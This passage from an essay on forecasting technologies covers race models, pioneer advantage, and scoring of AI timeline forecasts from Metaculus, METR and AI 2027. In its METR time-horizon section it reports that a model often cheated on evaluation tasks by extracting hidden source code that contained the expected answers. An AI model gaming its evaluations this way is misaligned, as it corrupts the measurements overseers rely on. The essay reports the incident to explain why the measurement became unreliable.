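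| Race | First success, on average | Chance of being first | Second success follows, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal, independent rivals | 4 years | 20% each | 5 years later |
| One of them twice as fast | 3.3 years | 33% for the fast rival, 17% for each other | 4.3 years later |
| Five equal rivals with a shared bottleneck | 19.2 years | 20% each | 3 months later |

The last column gives a way to test the model against history. If rivals keep finishing close together, they were probably all waiting for the same thing. The 2026 results fit that pattern, though the companies' choice of publication dates makes the finishes look closer than they were.

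A bottleneck also makes small head starts valuable. Suppose one of the five gets the missing component three months before the others. It has a 22% chance of finishing in those three months, and if it doesn't, it has the usual one chance in five. Its overall chance of being first is about 38%, higher than if it worked twice as fast. In the race without a bottleneck, a three-month head start would raise its chance only from 20% to 21%. When everybody is waiting for the same component, it is worth finding out who will get it first, such as a competitor that makes it or has a contract with the supplier.

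The model leaves out the ways rivals learn from one another, give up, merge or get more money when they seem to be ahead. With constant hazards, the date of the first success also carries no information about who achieved it, unlike in the case of the slow, thorough battery firm.

### Being first and winning the market

The first firm to produce a technology often does not come to dominate it. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used old publications to reconstruct the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers led the market in only 11% of the categories. The firms that took the lead during a market's early growth had entered it an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

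Earlier research made pioneers look much stronger, partly because it relied on surveys of surviving firms. A pioneer that went out of business could not answer, and a successful latecomer could describe itself as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis's approach avoids both problems, but they studied mostly consumer goods, and only categories that became established. Their sample therefore leaves out pioneers of products that nobody wanted, so the failure rate among all pioneers is probably higher than 47%.

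At these rates, a firm with a 20% chance of being first has only about a 2% chance of being first *and* later leading the market. It may still win by entering late. But if the eventual leader typically arrives more than a decade after the pioneer, a list of candidates made when the first product goes on sale may not include the winner.

Gwern notes that of the 272 car companies in 1909, three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. A forecaster who picked one of the 272 at random would have had about a 1% chance of naming one of the three. Even a complete list of car companies in 1909 would have left out Chrysler, one of the three, which did not exist until 1925, though it grew out of an older car maker that a careful forecaster could have included.

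Apple and Google, two latecomers, won most of the smartphone market. General Magic had worked on small networked touchscreen devices from 1989, and Nokia was already selling phones very successfully. A forecaster in 1990 would have had some reason to list either firm's technology but little reason to list Apple as a phone maker, and Google was not founded until 1998.

Gwern chose these cases because they are surprising, so they illustrate Golder and Tellis's count but cannot provide an independent estimate of the rate. They also suggest that insiders were not much better than outsiders at predicting the winner. Google's founders tried to sell the company to AltaVista, Excite and Yahoo in its early years, so they probably did not know what it would become. Lock-in can make the leader easier to identify, but only after the first sales.

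### From a class of actors to a name

A forecast of who will build a technology needs a rule for who gets the credit. On the day the companies released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". A forecaster could name either the three researchers or OpenAI as the solver of this problem, and should decide beforehand which answer counts. Mergers and joint ventures need a similar rule.

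The next step is to list everyone with the money, skills and organisation to do the work. For military innovations, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption capacity theory, which he summarises in Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In this theory, how fast an innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirement includes the cost of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military, which rivals generally find harder to copy. The organisational requirement is how far an armed force would have to change what it sees as its main task or lower the standing of its most powerful people, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

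The aircraft carrier shows that budgets and engineering skill are not enough to forecast who will make the most of an invention. On those measures, a forecaster in 1918 would have picked Britain, whose Royal Navy invented the carrier that year. But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz observes that leading armed forces often struggle with innovations that disrupt their organisation, because it is hard to argue for change when they believe they are already ahead.

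This is one case, and the navy with the more flexible organisation is easier to identify in hindsight than it would have been at the time. The theory also deals more with how innovations are adopted than with how they are invented, so it is more useful for forecasting who will dominate a technology than who will demonstrate it first. Companies can have the same difficulty, because a firm that earns its money from an old product has a reason to treat the new one as an accessory.

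Forecasters should then remove from the list anyone who could do the work but isn't seriously trying, as Germany wasn't with the atomic bomb. Hiring, construction and large orders for materials are better evidence of an attempt than ability alone.

With the list in hand, it is best to forecast the class of actors before any single one. The battery forecaster gave East Asian battery makers a 70% chance of selling the first solid-state car batteries, and gave the named firm 25%. If the firm is in that class, these forecasts imply that it has a 36% chance of being the winner if an East Asian maker wins. Writing down the 36% makes it easier to ask whether the firm is really so far ahead of the others in its class. A class also includes firms the forecaster has never heard of, so the class forecast would still be right if a Korean company founded in 2028 won.

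Some probability must go to entrants outside the listed classes, because giving them zero would mean an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score if one of them won. The race model offers one way to choose a figure. If a forecaster lists five equal rivals and suspects that two more of the same speed are at work, the unlisted pair should get 2/7, or 29%, and each listed rival 14% instead of 20%. The two extra rivals also bring the expected date forward, from 4 years to about 2.9. A forecaster who is often surprised by who succeeds may therefore also be expecting success too late.

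A record of earlier winners gives another estimate of the chance that a newcomer will win. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Suppose a field has had 20 comparable milestones, and six organisations have achieved exactly one each. The chance that the next milestone goes to an organisation with no earlier success is then about 6/20, or 30%.

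That figure includes newcomers the forecaster has already listed, so the share for unlisted ones should be smaller. But the rule assumes that the next milestone resembles the last twenty, and newcomers will be more likely to win than in the past if the work has become much cheaper. Golder and Tellis's 13-year gap is a reason to reserve a larger share for unlisted newcomers when forecasting who will lead the market than when forecasting who will be first.

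### When the name is the easy part

Some technologies are so expensive that few actors can attempt them. When President Kennedy announced in 1961 that the United States would land a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, the only plausible rival was the Soviet Union. If we treat the two as equally likely to get there first, there was only one bit of uncertainty about the actor. The year was more uncertain, and so was the implementation, because NASA did not decide until 1962 to land a small separate craft while the main one stayed in lunar orbit.

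The actor is also easy to predict when one organisation controls a necessary input, such as a patent, a mine or a machine that nobody else can make. In cases like these, forecasters can better spend their effort on predicting the date and the design.

A short list of candidates can go out of date when a forecast covers many years. If the cost of a project falls by 10% a year, a project that only two governments can afford today will cost about an eighth as much in 20 years, and dozens of companies may be able to afford it. In 2008, after three failed launches, the six-year-old company SpaceX put a rocket it had developed itself into orbit. For decades before that, it was reasonable to assume that an orbital rocket would come from a government programme or one of its established contractors.

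## A full example: forecasts of advanced AI checked against events up to 2026

People have published forecasts of artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to score form, timing and actor separately. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. The date of the theorem depends on what counts as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem, in 1996, but a stricter standard might accept only something like the paired proofs of VP ≠ VNP in 2026. Simon and Newell correctly predicted what computers would do, but they were decades too early whichever theorem we count.

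### Right function, wrong machine

Simon and Newell's programs followed handwritten rules, and many researchers long expected intelligence to come from adding more of them. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge as logical statements. Others expected to copy the brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which emulations of human brains do most of the work. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, general ability seemed likely to come from agents that learned by trial and error in increasingly rich game worlds.

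The systems that arrived learn mainly from text. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic and its rivals. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

None of the older expectations included the first stage, but the game players were right about the second. Hand-written logic is also still used in programs that check AI-written proofs line by line. Brain emulation has contributed least so far. A forecaster in 2016 who gave each of the three routes 30% and "something else" 10% would have a logarithmic score of 2.3 if a judge ruled that language models were "something else", and 1.2 if the judge credited the game players. The forecaster could have avoided disagreement over the ruling by stating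 beforehand how to score a mixture.

### Deadlines missed in both directions

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case of forecasts that were too early. In 2016 Ford announced that in 2021 it would be carrying ride-hailing passengers in cars without steering wheels or pedals. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they were paying to develop the technology. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, and there were none. But in October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of Phoenix. A prediction that such a service would exist somewhere by 2021 would therefore have been correct. Ford and Musk were wrong about which company would run it, and Musk also greatly overestimated how fast the technology would spread.

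Forecasts of AI in mathematics were wrong in the other direction. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The logarithmic penalties are 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

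The participants also underestimated AI on three sets of test questions. Across all four results, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The four errors aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. The participants weren't sceptical of all technology, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

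Across the 38 questions that had been decided, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that even the median beat the rule.

The contrast between cars and mathematics may come partly from how reliable each needs to be. The AI systems that reached gold level in 2025 solved five problems out of six, but a taxi that failed on one journey in six would be useless. Forecasters who see an impressive demonstration therefore have to ask how often the technology must work before anyone will use it.

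### Medians that kept moving

In 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2049. The median later fell to 2037 and then to 2033. By February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, 19 years earlier than in 2021, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. In July 2026 the median was 8 November 2030, seven months later than in February 2025.

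Forecasts for a companion question about "weakly general" AI shifted even more. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before and 2050 in early 2020. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of December 2026, and by July 2026 this had moved later, to September 2027.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. It requires one system to pass every test on a list, including exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. That was a natural test when games were a leading measure of AI, but companies now have little reason to build a system that passes the whole list. A question about when a technology will arrive can thus include a mistaken expectation about what form it will take. If it does, the date depends partly on how much anyone still cares about the old test.

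Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness on a larger scale. Katja Grace and colleagues, of AI Impacts, asked people who had published at leading conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by about 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and the date moved to 2047. But the 2023 survey also asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and the 50% date for that was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet their answers differed by 69 years, while the answer to the first question had moved only 14 years since 2016. Surveying more researchers would not remove this error, because they would all be responding to the same wording.

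Nobody can score those medians yet, but one nearer forecast from 2016 can be checked. The respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so about three years earlier.

### From the length of a task to a date

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff pay skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve to its successes. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

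1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets the steepness of the curve and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it is not the time an AI can work alone, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a person's daily job, which is usually messier than the tests and depends on knowledge of the workplace.

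*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gave an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the release of an AI that could complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Extending the faster trend of 2024–2025 gave early 2027.

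The same calculation can start from a later model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, so a month-long task (167 hours) was 5.0 doublings away. The table shows when the horizon would reach that length under three doubling times that METR has estimated.

| Doubling time, and the period it comes from | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019 onwards) | July 2028 | August 2029 |
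| 131 days (2023 onwards) | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 89 days (2024 onwards) | February 2027 | August 2027 |

The last column adds two doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that agents reach 80% success on a given task length about two doublings after they reach 50%, or 14 months at the original rate of seven months per doubling. That gap corresponds to b = 1 in the formula. On the same curve, 99% success would come 6.6 doublings after 50%, or nearly four years. METR has not tested reliability that high, so the curve may have a different shape there, but a delay of this kind may explain why a self-driving car can look almost finished for years.

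The date also depends on the choice of test tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because old models scored lower on the new set and recent ones higher. Over five doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by more than five months, though no AI had improved. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

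By mid-2026 the measurement was becoming unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lowest figure is almost exactly what the slow 196-day trend predicts for June 2026, and the other two are far above even the fastest trend. By the highest figure, the month-long horizon had already arrived two years ahead of the original range. METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not show whether its 2025 forecast was right.

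*METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and can no longer grow so quickly from a small base. It still suggests a median of three years to AGI. This approach is better than extending the curve alone, because the prediction about reinforcement learning can be checked too.

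### How the choice of input moves the date

Many forecasters estimate the date of advanced AI from the computing power used in training. They multiply it by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods achieve more with the same hardware, and predict when the product will reach some threshold.

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some of the most capable models of their time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the models took to train. But the 10²⁶ limit applies only to most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong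 page, that the company's largest may still exceed it.

Suppose that outsiders think a model took 10²⁷ operations to train when it took 10²⁶. If the computing power a smaller rival can afford grows fourfold a year, the rival will be able to train a similar model with the same methods 20 months sooner than the outsiders expect. The mistake affects the forecast of who will build such a model as well as when, since more firms can afford to train one than the outsiders think.

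The larger uncertainty is about algorithmic progress, and correcting the computing figure does not reduce it. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reports that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If computing power again grows fourfold a year, a threshold that needs 1,000 times today's product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency is 4.7 years away at 1.1-fold algorithmic progress a year, 2.8 years away at threefold, and just under one year away at 300-fold.

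Other forecasters measure the model itself. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and eight months at the new one.

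But loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than its o3 model even though it had a better loss. Measures of capability also did not speed up as sharply in 2026 as the improvement in OpenAI's loss did. A forecaster who switched from capability to loss that year would have moved the date much closer without a matching change in what the models could do.

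### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they gave the scenario's timeline less than a 50% chance.

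In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Most of the scenario's descriptions held up well. Personal-assistant agents existed but few people used them, while coding agents were changing how programmers worked. These developments were fairly easy to predict, since early versions of both kinds of agent already existed when the authors wrote the scenario.

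Dividing the predicted waits by 0.65 puts the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they preferred a later period, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July they estimated that progress was at about 75% of the predicted pace, and the same calculation then gives August 2027 to December 2028. The method assumes that progress in quantities such as revenue and test scores indicates progress towards superintelligence, which nobody has shown.

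Their personal forecasts moved in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029, later than in the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it forward to mid-2028, citing METR's new tasks, the latest models and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo now put at 4 months instead of 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by one new model and cut the estimate of the 80% time horizon needed from three years to one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

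By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had doubts about the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt more confident in them.

Less than three months later they changed their minds substantially. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. AP (2026) summarised it as showing that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a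 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would prefer to an entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The evidence behind this change is hard for outsiders to judge. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of a twofold speed-up was also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, a twofold speed-up gives the factor of 1.7, and the range of 1.3 to 3 puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. The team's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028,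 but they all start from much the same recent events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Who was supposed to lead

Few forecasters of AI predicted who would build it, and those who did have a poor record. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take the lead through a government programme to build computers for logical reasoning. The programme ended in 1992 without giving Japan that lead. The forecast depended on an assumption about what form AI would take, because excelling at logic machines would have given a country a good chance of leading only if those machines had been the way to AI.

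In December 2018 Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board that year, wrote to its leaders that the company had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later. A logarithmic scoring rule would give Musk's forecast an infinite penalty, but Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was arguably the dramatic change he had in mind, in which case the forecast's condition wasn't met and it can't be scored. A 2018 list of companies that might build advanced AI would have omitted Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, but "a large US laboratory" would have been a good forecast throughout.

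*AI 2027* calls its leading company OpenBrain, an invented name, so it makes no checkable forecast of which company will lead. The invented name also left its authors free to compare the scenario with different companies when they graded it. They compared OpenBrain's predicted revenue with OpenAI's, and its predicted research speed with Anthropic's. This is fair for judging how fast the leading companies are moving, but if each measure can be matched to whichever company is ahead on it, the scenario will look more accurate than it would for any single company.

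The prediction market Polymarket has offered monthly markets on which company's model will top a public ranking. These markets are useful for forecasting a few weeks ahead, when most of the competing models are already on sale, but they cannot show whether anyone could have named the leader five years earlier.

### Built, tested and released

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Someone who had predicted an October release was therefore wrong, though they may have had the same view of the technology as someone who correctly predicted that OpenAI would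 have such a model by October.

Anthropic also had models it had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes three of them on the company's charts, from August, September and November 2026, and reports that the last was clearly more capable than any Claude model on sale. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an earlier internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, while the better of two other models scored 54.8%. The commentary suggests that Anthropic may have thought this earlier model too dangerous to release or likely to help competitors, or may have built it only for internal work.

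This matters for anyone who extends a trend, because most public trends use release dates. Suppose companies start to hold their best models back for five months. At a doubling time of 131 days, the public time horizon would be less than half that of the best existing models, and the trend would appear to slow while the delay was growing. A forecaster should decide whether the event being forecast is a finished model, a published test or a product people can buy, because the last two depend on decisions that a capability curve can't predict.

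### What the moving dates mean

Sceptics can point to this history as evidence that nobody can forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Metaculus's median shifted by 19 years in about four years, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier. If experts change their answer every few months, a decision-maker has little reason to trust the latest one.

The forecasters can reply that they learned something each time. Lifland and Kokotajlo found an error in one graph in *AI 2027*. Coding time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on the mistaken curve, but at 104% of the pace on a typical curve from the underlying model. A careful person can correct an out-of-date doubling time, an overestimate of the computing power behind a model, or an old video game left in the definition.

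One way to test these views against each other is to check whether forecasts moved in a predictable direction. Good forecasts should change when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict which way, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier three times in a row, to 2037, 2033 and then 2030. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have gone the same way one time in four, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the forecasters were slow to react.

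The size of the revisions can be checked too. If a forecaster starts with a probability p that an event will happen by a fixed date and revises it until the answer is known, the squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who moves between 50% and 70% seven times has already reached 0.28 before the event is decided. One such case could be bad luck, but the same result over many questions would show that the forecaster was reacting to noise. To run this test, forecasters would have to publish the chance of the same event by the same date each time. The AI Futures Project has given median dates for an AI coder and then for an AI researcher, so its revisions are hard to add up. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel a question from summer 2025 again,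 which is a step toward the repeated forecasts this test needs.

So far the evidence favours a middle position. Many of the errors could be corrected, but people mostly found them after the event. One team had spent the year improving its model, yet in August 2026 it gave a probability of under 4% to an outcome it believed had happened by November. Correcting past mistakes had not widened its range of forecasts enough to allow for that outcome.

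| Part | What can be scored | What cannot be scored yet |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Mostly right, though often decades early: chess, new theorems, essays, coding agents | Whether AI can do every job, including physical work |
| Implementation | Mostly wrong before language models; game-playing research supplied one of the two training stages | Whether language-model agents will lead to superintelligence or another design will replace them |
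| Timing | Too early for chess and for Ford's and Musk's robotaxis; too late for the Olympiad and school essays; *AI 2027* at 65–75% of its predicted pace | Metaculus's median of November 2030; the researchers' 2047 and 2116; the 2027 date of Lifland and colleagues; the estimate of under 1% for AGI by 2043 |
| Actor | Japan wrong; OpenAI wrongly dismissed, unless Microsoft's money voids the forecast; "a large US laboratory" would have been right | Who will dominate in the long run; *AI 2027* named no real company |

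## Deciding what to do when the outcome is clearer than its date

When a decision has to be made without a reliable date, the usefulness of a forecast depends on how long the decision-maker can wait and whether it matters who builds the technology. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet. An investor whose money lasts three years has a 14% chance of seeing it arrive in time. If the investor also has to pick the right firm, and has a 25% chance of doing so, the chance of success falls below 4%, which makes the forecast nearly worthless to the investor. A government planning defences that will last 40 years has an 87% chance of needing them in that time, whoever builds the technology, so the forecast is very useful to it even without a reliable date.

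### Why a society can use a forecast that a founder cannot

Gwern imagines someone who knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion by 2010. That person could not have bought shares in "social networking", because no index of it existed. If they had bought Google shares hoping that Google's network, Orkut, would win, they would have made money, but for reasons unrelated to Orkut. Even an index fund can fail, because a new private company may take the whole market while every firm in the fund goes bankrupt.

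A founder can enter the market directly, but only a few times in a lifetime. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth $100 million to society, of which the founder keeps $10 million. On average the attempt returns $5 million to society but only $500,000 to the founder, so the founder would do better not to try. A society that funds 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Gwern concludes that rapid progress needs people who will try even when it is not in their own interest.

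The weak point is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Twenty founders who all need the same missing component will fail together, as the early makers of virtual-reality headsets did.

### Trying failed ideas again

A funder of many attempts has to decide how often to retry a failed idea. Gwern borrows a rule called Thompson sampling, which tries each option in proportion to how likely it currently seems to be the best. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that a trial that splits patients equally between two treatments gives half of them the worse one, whereas Thompson's rule assigns more patients to the better one as evidence builds up.

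*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A "greedy" rule, which always picks the option with the best estimated success rate, would probably keep picking the first forever. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never. The third has the same average as the second, but after only five tries it could still turn out to be the best.

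A smaller example shows why Thompson sampling retries a kind of project that has failed. Suppose a funder's usual projects succeed 30% of the time, and a new kind of project could have any success rate, with all rates equally likely at first. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the new kind is better than the usual kind is 0.7^(n+1), and Thompson sampling tries it again with that probability.

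| Failures so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying it in the next round | 70% | 49% | 34% | 12% | 2% |

After five failures, the next attempt comes about nine rounds later on average, and after ten failures, about 50 rounds later. A greedy funder would estimate the success rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). After two failures that estimate is 25%, below the usual 30%, so the funder would never try the new kind again. Even if the new kind succeeds 60% of the time, twice the usual rate, its first two attempts will both fail in 16% of cases, and the greedy funder will then abandon it.

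The basic rule assumes that success rates stay the same, but a cheaper component can make a bad idea good. Gwern therefore points to a version for "restless" options, whose value can change even while nobody is trying them. A simple way to allow for this is to halve the weight of old failures every five years. Ten failures then count as two and a half after ten years, and the chance of another attempt rises from 2% to 29%.

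Gwern suggests that an investment firm could list good ideas that have failed several times and try them again after 2.5 years, then after another 5, 10 and 20. This limits the losses on a hopeless idea, but it can be slow. The attempts come in years 2.5, 7.5, 17.5 and 37.5, so an idea that becomes workable in year 8 waits almost a decade. Gwern's alternative, trying again whenever the cost of computing falls tenfold, works better if the idea failed because computing was too expensive.

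All this is an analogy, and there is little evidence that real investors behave this way. Gwern cites a study of traders on the website eToro who mostly copied popular strategies but occasionally tried unpopular ones. Those traders could try and drop a strategy far more easily than anyone can start and close a company.

### When waiting pays

Thompson sampling suits problems where people can tolerate a failed attempt and try again. When a hazard may do its damage the first time it appears, people instead have to decide whether to start preparing now or later.

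If preparation starts after s years and takes p years, and the hazard rate is 5% a year, the chance that the event comes before preparation is finished is 1 − 0.95^(s + p).

| Work starts | Six years to prepare | Three years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| In five years | 43% | 34% | 26% |
| In ten years | 56% | 49% | 43% |

Whether the lower risk is worth the money depends on the cost of preparing and the loss it would prevent. Suppose the event has a 5% chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already, preparation takes six years and is paid for at the start, interest is 4% a year, and the finished defences last for ever and prevent the entire loss. Waiting a year saves 8.7% of the cost on average, partly through interest and partly because the event might happen during that year, in which case the money would have been wasted. But waiting also means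 that the defences are ready a year later. The chance that the event happens in that extra year is 0.95⁶ × 0.05, or 3.7%, which makes the expected loss 2.8% of the full loss in today's money. Waiting therefore saves money on average only if the loss is less than 8.7/2.8, or about 3.1, times the cost.

If the hazard rate is constant, weighing preparation against waiting gives the same answer every year, so if it is right to wait one year, it is right never to prepare. Waiting makes sense as a temporary policy only if something is going to change, such as the price of preparing or what people know about the danger.

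| What will change | Start now if the loss is more than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 times the cost |
| The cost falls by 10% a year | 6.4 times the cost |
| A one-year study will show whether the danger is real (50% chance) | 39 times the cost |
| The same study takes five years | 12 times the cost |

Waiting for a quick study is usually worthwhile, because half the time it saves the programme's whole cost. The exception is when the possible loss is enormous. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) quotes an estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Under the table's assumptions, a programme that could prevent a tenth of such a loss would be worth starting without waiting for the one-year study, as long as it cost no more than about $35 billion.

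A forecast of the date helps most when it shows that preparation can safely wait a few years. In the earlier example of a product whose price has to fall from 100 to 10, the trend alone gave less than a 1% chance of success within ten years. Anyone who needed six years to prepare for that product could have waited four years at almost no risk. After the forecaster allowed for a possible breakthrough and the other uncertainties, the chance rose to 10%, and so did the risk of being unprepared after a four-year wait.

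### Buying options and spreading bets

A decision-maker can also prepare partially, spending a little now to be able to act faster later. In the first table, cutting the preparation time from six years to one lets the work start five years later at the same risk.

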